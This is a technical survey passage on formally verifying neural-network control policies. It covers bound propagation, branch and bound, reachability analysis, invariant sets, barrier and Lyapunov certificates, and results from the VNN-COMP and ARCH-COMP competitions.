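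The encoding needs one ReLU per clause and two per variable. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, let $s = p + (1 - q) + r$. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$ is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. A simple version of the network then has two outputs,

$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_{\text{clauses } j} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_j), \qquad y_2 = \sum_{\text{variables } i} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(p_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2p_i - 1)\big].$$

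The output $y_1$ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The output $y_2$ rules out meaningless inputs such as 0.5. Each of its terms equals the smaller of $p_i$ and $1 - p_i$, so $y_2$ is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input in the box gives $y_1 \geq 1$ and $y_2 \leq 0$. A verifier that could always decide this quickly would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. So unless P = NP, any method that is always fast and sound must leave some true properties unproved.

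NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real instances are manageable. Ladner and colleagues' set contains 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bounds that are fast to compute with the case-splitting of exact methods. The verifier first bounds the specification over the whole box. If the bound is too loose to decide the specification, the verifier splits the box in two, bounds each half, and keeps splitting any piece that is still undecided. It returns a proof once it has proved the specification on every piece, a counterexample if it finds one, or "unknown" if it runs out of time. α,β-CROWN uses gradients to search for a counterexample before it starts branch and bound, because finding one makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

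In the running example, a single cut at $x = 0$ makes both neurons linear on each half, so the verifier obtains $u = -x$ exactly.

The cut works this well only because the midpoint falls on the kink in the ReLUs. If the box were $[-1, 0.9]$, the midpoint would be −0.05 and the piece $[-0.05, 0.9]$ would still contain the kink. The slack in the bound on $u + x$ would fall from about 0.47 to 0.05, which is enough to prove the 0.6 limit. However, further halving would never prove that $u + x$ is at most zero, because some piece would always contain the kink in its interior.

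Splitting on neurons avoids this problem. The verifier considers one case in which a neuron's input is positive and another in which it is negative, and the neuron is linear in both. Splitting on neurons also helps when the network has many inputs. Halving every side of a box gives 32 pieces for five inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. Splitting on neurons can still require exponentially many cases, since each undecided neuron may double the number.

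For networks with few inputs, α,β-CROWN usually splits the input box. It multiplies the width of each side by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the current linear bound, and splits the side with the largest product. A GPU can then bound tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once.

Combining tighter bounds with splitting helps tools verify more properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Ladner and colleagues tested tools on 186 properties, 139 of them true, and allowed 116 seconds for each property. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved 54 of the true properties. Agate, an early prototype that combines interval propagation with splitting, proved 85. α,β-CROWN and four other tools that combine tighter bounds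 with splitting proved all 139. The tools differ in other ways, including hardware, but the gap is large. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished.

### What a single-decision property covers

All these methods analyse a single decision. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, as opposed to multi-step verification, which analyses the closed loop over time.

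In their example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, the policy uses distance readings to score forward, left and right, and takes the action with the highest score. To prove that the robot never chooses forward, a verifier must show that, for every set of readings in a box around the nominal one, the left or right score exceeds the forward score.

Bounding each score separately is often too crude. Suppose the left score always exceeds the forward score by 0.3, while the forward score varies from 0.2 to 0.6. The left score then varies from 0.5 to 0.9, and the ranges overlap even though forward never has the highest score. A verifier that uses linear relaxation can bound the difference between the scores directly. It may still have to split the box, because the left score may exceed the forward score in one part and the right score may exceed it in another, with neither exceeding it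 everywhere.

A proof of this property doesn't establish that turning is safe. There may be another obstacle on the left, or the robot may be moving too fast to turn in time. The robot may also turn left, then right, and never get past the obstacle. The proof covers only readings near the nominal one, so an obstacle at a different angle requires a separate box. Describing the exact set of readings that lead to a bad action is even harder.

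Tools that analyze one step at a time can still contribute to multi-step guarantees. Li and colleagues treat the policy, the dynamics and any other function of the state as one large network, so the same bounding methods apply to the whole. For example, a verifier can bound the next state directly, or check that a measure of distance from the target falls at every step.

### How well the tools perform

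The main comparison of these tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers give every tool the same networks, boxes and specifications, and run them on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100.

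*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, and the extended track had 9, which fewer than half the participants had voted to include. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT, which bounds sets of outputs layer by layer, with 1,228.4.

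SobolBox came last in 2025. It estimates a network's output range from sampled inputs and local search, so its proofs are unsound by design. On one text-classification benchmark, it declared 795 of 1,080 properties proved, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of the properties SobolBox declared proved were false.

In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400, and settled about 94% of the properties. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

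NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 text-classification properties correctly in 2026, but the penalty for its 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had returned "unknown" for those 86, it would have gained about 89 points and overtaken PyRAT for third place.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers in 2026, the tool ACT declared all 200 properties proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Another benchmark addresses this by planting counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in 2026 was on that benchmark.

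Several benchmarks come from control. The table gives the 2026 results for those in the regular track.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Tools that settled all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 9 |
| Cersyve | Combines a policy, dynamics and a safety certificate | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 3 |
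| LSNC-ReLU | Combines a drone policy, dynamics and a stability certificate | 275 | 6 | 80 | 2 |

LinearizeNN checks that the controller's output stays within a margin of a linear function of the state, like the 0.6 limit in the running example. The extended track also included 50 properties of an adaptive cruise controller, and α,β-CROWN proved or disproved all of them.

Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on policies for standard reinforcement-learning tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other policies, tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

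A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its properties. LSNC-ReLU has only 275 parameters, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove any of its 68 true properties. This is probably because the image properties allow only small changes to one picture, whereas LSNC-ReLU's drone properties must hold across a whole region of states and depend on how the policy and the dynamics interact.

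## Following every trajectory for a fixed number of steps

A verifier that can bound a policy's actions over a region of states can also bound the states those actions lead to. Forward reachability analysis repeats this calculation at each time step, starting from the whole set of initial states, so one computation covers infinitely many trajectories up to a chosen horizon.

### The basic procedure

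The reachable set $S_k$ contains every state that the closed loop can occupy after $k$ steps from the initial set $S_0$. Each set follows from the one before:

$$S_{k+1} = \{F(s, \pi(s)) : s \in S_k\}.$$

These sets usually have shapes too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier computes an over-approximation $\hat S_k$ of each one. It starts with $\hat S_0 = S_0$ and repeats four operations:

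1. Bound the actions that the policy can take in $\hat S_k$.
2. Apply the dynamics to the states in $\hat S_k$ together with those actions.
3. Enclose the result in a shape that is easy to store, such as a box, and make it large enough to cover every approximation error. This enclosure is $\hat S_{k+1}$.
4. Compare $\hat S_{k+1}$ with the unsafe set or the goal set.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves by induction that the set computed for each step contains every state the system can occupy at that step. The first set contains every possible starting state. If $\hat S_k$ contains every state the system can occupy at step $k$, then $\hat S_{k+1}$ contains all successors of those states, and therefore every state the system can occupy at step $k+1$.

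The policy is safe up to the horizon if no computed set overlaps the unsafe set. To prove that the policy reaches a goal, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) checks whether the whole computed set lies inside the goal at any single step. This is stricter than the specification, which lets trajectories arrive at different times. If the check fails, the result is "unknown".

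### The running example over several steps

After one step of the running example, interval bounds put the state in $[-1.5, 1.5]$ and linear relaxation with $\alpha = 1/2$ puts it in $[-0.75, 0.75]$. The interval result is wider because it allows the action $u = 1$ at $x = 1$, where the policy outputs −1.

If the state lies in $[-h, h]$, the bound on the next state has half-width $1.5h$ with intervals and $0.75h$ with linear relaxation. Starting from $h = 1$ and repeating each calculation gives the following half-widths.

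| Steps | True set, $0.5^k$ | Linear relaxation, $0.75^k$ | Intervals, $1.5^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.563 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.316 | 5.06 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 38.4 |

Linear relaxation proves that $|x|$ never exceeds 1. It also proves that every trajectory comes within 0.1 of zero after nine steps, although four are enough. (After eight steps the bound is 0.1001.) The interval bound leaves the safe range at the first step and keeps growing, so it proves neither property, even though the closed loop is stable.

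Tuning the slopes can reduce the error. With $\alpha = 1$, the upper bound on the next state becomes $0.25x + 0.25h$, which is at most $0.5h$, and the lower bound mirrors it. The relaxation then gives the true half-width of $0.5^k$. For larger networks, slopes that remove all the error rarely exist, so some usually remains at each step.

### How errors accumulate

Part of the error comes from treating the state and the action as independent. This can happen even with good network bounds if one tool analyses the network and another analyses the dynamics. In the example, linear relaxation with $\alpha = 1/2$ allows actions between −1.5 and 1.5. If the network tool passes on only that range, the dynamics tool must pair every state with every action in the range. It then bounds the next state by $[-1.75, 1.75]$, which is wider than the bound from plain intervals.

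The remedy is to describe the state and the action with shared variables. Let $a$ and $b$ each range over $[-1, 1]$, and write

$$x = a, \qquad u = -a + 0.5b.$$

Here $a$ identifies the starting state and $b$ covers the error in the network bound. The $a$ terms in the state and the action partly cancel, so the next state is $0.5a + 0.25b$ and the half-width is 0.75 again. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, use shared variables like these to preserve linear dependencies between the network and the physical system.

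Enclosing each set in a simple shape adds more error. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. If the initial set is an axis-aligned square, the true set after eight steps is the same square. But after one step, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the rotated square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the original, and the next step rotates that whole box, including the corners outside the true set. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

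Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two ways of computing the reachable sets. Concrete reachability encloses the states in a new box at every step and discards the relationships between variables and between steps. Symbolic reachability bounds each later state by linear functions of the starting state, which preserves those relationships but takes more computation. Their verifier, CLIPPER, uses the concrete method by default and switches to the symbolic one at steps where a check fails. The symbolic method still needs the boxes, because a linear relaxation is valid only over a known range.

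For nonlinear systems, algorithms can reduce the wrapping effect, but none avoids it entirely, as Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues note in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*. The errors also compound, because a wider set loosens the action bounds, which widens the next set further. The computed sets can therefore grow without limit even when every simulated trajectory settles down.

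### Shapes for storing reachable sets

Boxes are cheap, but they cannot represent a relationship between two variables. A zonotope can. It is a set of the form

$$\{\,c + a_1 g_1 + \dots + a_m g_m \;:\; -1 \leq a_i \leq 1\,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and each vector $g_i$ is a direction in which the set extends. A linear map, such as a rotation, simply transforms the centre and the vectors, so a zonotope follows the rotating square exactly.

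Every zonotope is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nonlinear dynamics often bend sets into nonconvex shapes. For example, the points $(a, a^2)$ form a curve, and any convex set containing the curve also contains points above it. Polynomial zonotopes can be nonconvex because they allow powers and products of the variables $a_i$. In *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) showed that these sets substantially reduce the wrapping effect on nonlinear systems.

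Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, replace each neuron with a quadratic function plus an error range. For a ReLU with inputs between $-h$ and $h$, one of their formulas gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \approx \frac{(x+h)^2}{4h},$$

which is never too low and is at most $h/4$ too high. In the running example, applying it to both neurons makes the squared terms cancel, leaving $u = -x$ with an error of at most $h/4$. The next state then has a half-width of $0.625h$, and five steps are enough to prove that every trajectory is within 0.1 of zero. The cancellation depends on both neurons using the same variable for $x$.

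Taylor models are an older alternative, common in tools that follow continuous motion. A Taylor model is a polynomial, usually a truncated Taylor series, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Kochdumper and colleagues found that this interval can grow rapidly from step to step. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, use Taylor models for the dynamics and zonotopes for the network, and convert between the two. Kochdumper and colleagues report that this conversion loses dependencies.

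A Taylor series is also accurate only near the point around which it is built, while a verifier needs accuracy over a whole set. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with

$$\frac{1}{1 + 25x^2} = 1 - 25x^2 + 625x^4 - \dots$$

The Taylor series converges only for $|x| < 0.2$. At $x = 1$ the tenth-degree term alone is almost 10 million, although the function never exceeds 1. Over $[-1, 1]$, a tenth-degree Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times wider than the true range, and adding terms widens it further. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Xie and Alanwar used Chebyshev polynomials to prove closed-loop specifications that had remained unknown with Taylor polynomials. When the dynamics are polynomial, the choice between the two makes no difference.

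More expressive shapes can require too much computation in large systems. Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER, which reports boxes, with CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, on discrete-time versions of standard control problems. CORA was faster on a steering problem called Unicycle (13.3 seconds against 79.1), probably because the turning vehicle rotates the reachable set. But CORA failed on an airplane problem with 12 state variables, for which CLIPPER computed the reachable sets in 14.6 seconds.

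### Motion between decisions

A digital controller usually picks an action, holds it for a fixed interval and then picks another, while the physical system moves continuously. Checking the system only when the controller picks an action could miss a brief collision that occurs between decisions.

Kochdumper and colleagues handle this by treating the action as an extra state variable that does not change during the interval. In each control cycle, the verifier bounds the actions, combines them with the reachable states and computes two sets. The first contains the states at the end of the interval and becomes the starting point for the next cycle. The second contains every state that can occur during the interval, and the verifier uses it to check safety.

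A simpler approach replaces the continuous motion with discrete steps, but the proof then applies only to the discrete model. Xie and Alanwar point out that extending the proof to the physical motion requires a bound on the discretisation error and another on what happens between steps.

### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the dynamics. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes, which are sets with flat faces.

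The table gives the results for 11 of the benchmarks, some of which have several controllers or specifications. Times are in seconds, and a dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| TORA, stay in a box | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 65.6 |
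| TORA, reach a goal (tanh) | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| TORA, reach a goal (sigmoid) | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | refuted, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, wider limits | unknown | proved, 67.3 | – | proved, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 | – | refuted, 0.4 |
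| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | – | refuted, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | inconsistent | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 32.6 | proved, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
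| CartPole | proved for a smaller set, 227.2 | unknown | – | – |

TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating arm. The report's results table lists a refutation for immrax on attitude control, but its text describes a proof.

At least one tool proved 11 of these 15 cases for the full initial set. In another two, the property is false. On the airplane, for example, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods. To rule out rounding errors as the cause of a violation, CORA and JuliaReach compute a guaranteed enclosure around the failing trajectory.

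The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response, but the tools fixed the choice in advance. With the middle acceleration, they proved safety for two of four initial climb rates and refuted it for the other two. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, they proved safety for only one. The refutations show that the original specification fails for those climb rates, but the proofs do not show that it holds for the others, because a pilot could mix the choices.

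No tool fully verified spacecraft docking or CartPole. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other craft. The margin is also small. At the nearest starting position the limit is about 0.403, and the fastest starting speed is about 0.396, so even a small over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of each initial velocity component, which leaves a quarter of the initial set. CartPole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and its specification covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so errors propagate through 400 decisions before that period begins.

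The previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, including NNV, which did not return in 2026. The four returning tools proved, refuted and left unknown essentially the same cases in both years. The main improvement was JuliaReach's speed. Its time on the double pendulum with wider limits fell from 40 minutes to 14, and on TORA's stay-in-a-box specification from 232 seconds to 66.

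The controllers are also small, with no more than a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each. Verifiers can analyze far larger networks one decision at a time. Many of the controllers were trained to imitate another controller, and Sasaki and colleagues identify only the docking and navigation controllers as trained by reinforcement learning.

### Verdicts that depend on the model

The results for the single pendulum differ because the tools modeled the controller differently. Three tools modeled it as holding each action for 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum enters the required range in time. In immrax, the controller reacted continuously, and a trajectory from one corner of the initial set entered the range too late.

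Discretisation can also change whether a specification holds. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with Euler steps, as the competition's rules recommend for discrete-time analysis. The specification for the single pendulum then fails. Both of TORA's goal-reaching specifications also fail, although all four tools had proved them in continuous time.

### How much of the state space the proofs cover

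Many of the initial sets are tiny. In the first TORA specification, each of the four state variables starts in a range of width 0.1 and must stay between −2 and 2. The initial set therefore occupies

$$\left(\frac{0.1}{4}\right)^4 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

of the safe box, or about four ten-millionths of its volume. Covering the whole safe box would take 2.56 million such sets. At CROWN-Reach's 2.9 seconds each, that is about 85 days of computation, and some sets near the edge would probably fail because the specification is false there.

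The unicycle starts about 10.5 units from its goal, but its starting position varies by only 0.05 along each axis, and its heading and speed by 0.01. In attitude control, each of the six variables starts within a range of width 0.01. The navigation robot starts in a square with sides of 0.2, always at rest and facing the same way.

A few sets are larger. In the cruise-control benchmark, the distance to the car ahead can start anywhere from 79 to 100. The quadrotor's position and velocity can each start up to 0.4 from zero in three directions, although its angles and rotation rates must all start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach had to split this initial set into 1,024 pieces to prove the case. JuliaReach proved it only for a set 100 times narrower in each of the six varying dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. CORA's CartPole proof covers 40% of the original range for each of four variables,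 or about 2.6% of the volume.

The proofs for full initial sets in the table also have short horizons, between 1 and 20 seconds of motion. The cruise-control proof, for instance, rules out an unsafe distance only for the first five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake.

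## Guarantees without a time limit

A car may follow another for hours, so a proof that covers five seconds of braking leaves most of the journey unchecked. Extending the reachability calculation indefinitely, step by step, would never finish. A proof for all time instead uses a property that every step preserves, so if it holds now, it holds after every later step.

### Invariant sets

An invariant set $I$ is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. A policy is safe for all time if some set $I$ contains the whole initial set, contains no unsafe state, and satisfies

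$$F(s, \pi(s)) \in I \quad \text{for every } s \in I.$$

The proof is by induction. Every trajectory starts in $I$, and if it is in $I$ at one step, the condition puts it in $I$ at the next.

The condition concerns a single step, so a verifier can check it with the bounds used for reachability. In the running example, linear relaxation with $\alpha = 1/2$ maps $[-1, 1]$ into $[-0.75, 0.75]$, which lies inside $[-1, 1]$. This proves that $|x|$ never exceeds 1. The slack in the bound does not accumulate, because the verifier does not propagate the result through another step.

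Finding the set is the hard part, because the safe states often don't form an invariant set. Suppose a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 8 m/s, and its brakes can reduce its speed by only 1 m/s every second. The gap would have to shrink by 32 m before the car matched the other's speed. The car is safe now, but it will crash whatever the policy does, so a safe invariant set has to exclude this state.

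*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) finds invariant sets by computing the reachable states step by step until a step adds no new ones. If the set for step $k$ lies inside the union of the earlier sets, no trajectory can leave that union. The policy is then safe for all time if the union contains no unsafe state.

Whether the sets stop growing depends on their shape. In cruise control, boxes bound each variable separately, so they lose information about the gap between the cars and soon include a collision. Octagons also bound sums and differences of variables, so they preserve that information. But both cars drive forward forever, so each new octagon contains positions that no earlier one did. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a shape that bounds the gap and the speeds but not the absolute positions.

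The tested policies were trained by reinforcement learning, and each had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The steps and times are averages over the successful proofs.

| Problem | Shape | Policies proved safe | Steps until the sets stopped growing | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 |
| Cruise control, exact readings | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 |
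| Cruise control, readings off by up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 |

The 17 cruise-control policies without a proof under sensor error may still be safe, because the method cannot prove a policy unsafe and was limited to 300 seconds for each. The starting ranges printed for cruise control probably contain an error, since they include the hopeless 30 m gap described above. The cart-pole proofs cover only the angle of the pole. Bacci and colleagues removed the limits on the cart's position, so a policy that balances the pole while the cart runs off the track would pass.

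### Induction over several steps

A true safety property can fail the one-step check because of states that the closed loop never reaches. Suppose the policy has a fault that sends any state with $|x| > 0.9$ to 2, and the initial set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The policy is safe because $|x|$ only shrinks from there. But 0.95 satisfies $|x| \leq 1$ and its successor, 2, does not, so the check fails.

Induction over $k$ steps, or $k$-induction, proves that if the property holds for $k$ consecutive states, it also holds for the next one. A separate check covers the first $k$ states of every trajectory. Here $k = 2$ is enough. If two consecutive states both satisfy $|x| \leq 1$, the earlier one cannot have triggered the fault, so the later one satisfies $|x| \leq 0.45$ and its successor is safe.

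Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Aurora, a learned network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, their tool looks for a violation $k$ steps long and also attempts a proof by $k$-induction, stopping when either succeeds. On Aurora, it stopped at $k = 1$ or $2$. It found that Aurora does not always lower its sending rate at the next step when the network is congested. They then used bisection to find how severe the congestion has to be before Aurora always slows down.

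### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes an invariant set by a formula. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive on the set and negative outside it. For a system that moves continuously, with $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \;\geq\; -\alpha\,h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \geq 0,$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes along the trajectory. Since $h$ can shrink no faster than exponentially, $h(x(t)) \geq e^{-\alpha t}\,h(x(0)) \geq 0$. The trajectory may approach the boundary of the set, but it cannot cross it.

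In discrete time the corresponding condition is $h(x_{t+1}) \geq (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$, with $\alpha$ at most 1. In the running example, we can use $h(x) = 1 - x^2$. The value of $h$ at the next state is $1 - 0.25x^2$, which is never smaller than $h(x)$, so $[-1, 1]$ is invariant.

The set where $h \geq 0$ usually has a curved boundary, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore enclose the set in a box and use the verifier to prove that, for every $x$ in the box, either $h(x) < 0$ or the barrier condition holds. Branch and bound splits the box and discards each piece once it proves either alternative for the whole piece. The barrier condition includes the gradient of $h$, which the tool computes as an extra part of the network and bounds in the same way.

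A control barrier function meets a weaker condition, that in each state at least one available action satisfies the inequality. It shows that a safe action always exists, but a verifier still has to check that the trained policy chooses one.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function keeps trajectories inside a set without bringing them to a target. Control theorists prove settling with a Lyapunov function $V$, which acts like an energy that the closed loop keeps losing. With the target at $x = 0$, the discrete-time conditions are

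$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) \leq (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t),$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Applying the last condition repeatedly gives $V(x_t) \leq (1-\kappa)^t\,V(x_0)$, which tends to zero. Since a continuous $V$ is zero only at the target, a trajectory that stays in a bounded region must approach the target. In the running example $V(x) = x^2$ works with $\kappa = 0.75$, because each step multiplies $x^2$ by 0.25. The starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target make up its region of attraction.

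Verification is difficult close to the target, where the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero but the slack in the bounds does not. In the running example, linear relaxation over $[-1, 1]$ bounds the next state to within 0.25 of $0.5x$. The proof that $x^2$ decreases therefore holds only when $0.5|x| + 0.25 < |x|$, or $|x| > 0.5$. Repeating the calculation on $[-0.5, 0.5]$ extends the proof to $|x| > 0.25$, and each further repetition halves the remaining unproven interval but never eliminates it.

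A common remedy is to leave out a small ball around the target. The proof then shows that trajectories get close to the target, but not that they converge to it. For continuous time, Li and colleagues check the decrease only where $V$ lies between two levels $c_1 < c_2$. They also check that trajectories cannot leave through the sides of the box. Together, these checks prove that every trajectory starting with $V \leq c_2$ reaches the region $V \leq c_1$ in finite time and stays there.

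Inside the ball, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* replaces the closed loop with a linear approximation, whose stability is easy to check, and bounds the approximation error using second derivatives. It estimates those derivatives from sampled points, so this part of the proof isn't sound. For one of its systems, a magnet holding up an iron ball, it could fail if the true derivatives were more than about 1.5 times the largest sampled values.

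A related certificate proves contraction, which means that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks, as it does in the running example. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a pendulum controller together with such a certificate, then checks the certificate using interval bounds on small pieces of the state space.

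### Why the certified region is a sublevel set

A box may not be invariant even if a verifier has proved that $V$ decreases at every state in it. For example, if $V = x^2 + y^2$ and the box runs from −1 to 1 in both $x$ and $y$, a step from $(0.9, 0.9)$ to $(1.2, 0)$ lowers $V$ from 1.62 to 1.44 but leaves the box, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

A trajectory that starts with $V < 1$ stays in the box, because each next state also has $V < 1$ and every point outside the box has $V > 1$. The certified region is therefore the disc $V < 1$. A set like this, containing all the states in the box where $V$ is below some level, is called a sublevel set.

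Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give the general rule. Let $X$ be the verified box, and let $c^*$ be the lowest value of $V$ in a region outside $X$ that includes every point outside $X$ reachable from it in one step. If $x$ is in $X$ and $V(x) < c^*$, the next state has a lower $V$, so it cannot lie in that outer region and must be in $X$. The same argument applies at each later step.

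The sublevel set can be much smaller than the box. The disc covers 79% of its square, but with six state variables the corresponding ball fills only 8% of the box. Long, thin sublevel sets fill an even smaller share.

Requiring $V$ to decrease throughout the box can also be too strict, because the condition may fail in a corner that the certificate doesn't need. Li and colleagues choose a level $\rho$ in advance and use the verifier to prove that every state $x_t$ in the box either has $V(x_t) \geq \rho$, as those corners do, or is followed by a state in the box with $V(x_{t+1}) \leq (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$.

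The same approach can handle disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most $d$ to $V$ at each step, the set where $V \leq \rho$ remains invariant as long as $d \leq \kappa\rho$, since $(1-\kappa)\rho + d$ is then at most $\rho$. With $V = |x|$, the policy in the running example has $\kappa = 0.5$, so a state that starts in $[-1, 1]$ stays there even if a disturbance pushes it by up to 0.5 at every step. This guarantee holds for every sequence of such disturbances, whereas certificates for random dynamics bound the probability of failure.

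### How large the certified regions are

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six kinds of Lyapunov function on an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. Every policy was a neural network with 177 parameters. Five of the Lyapunov functions were also neural networks, which had 321 to 342 parameters and were trained together with the policy. The sixth was a fixed quadratic function, so only the policy needed training.

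Their preferred certificate, called a PLNet, is

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\,\|\mathcal{G}(x) - \mathcal{G}(0)\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a network built to stretch every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$, with $\mu > 0$. This makes $V$ positive away from the target by construction, so only the decrease needs checking. It also keeps the sublevel sets from becoming too thin. If the box extends a distance $d$ from the target in each direction, then $V$ is at least $\mu^2 d^2/2$ outside it. A ball of radius $r$ has $V$ at most $\nu^2 r^2/2$, so the certified region contains every ball with $r < \mu d/\nu$.

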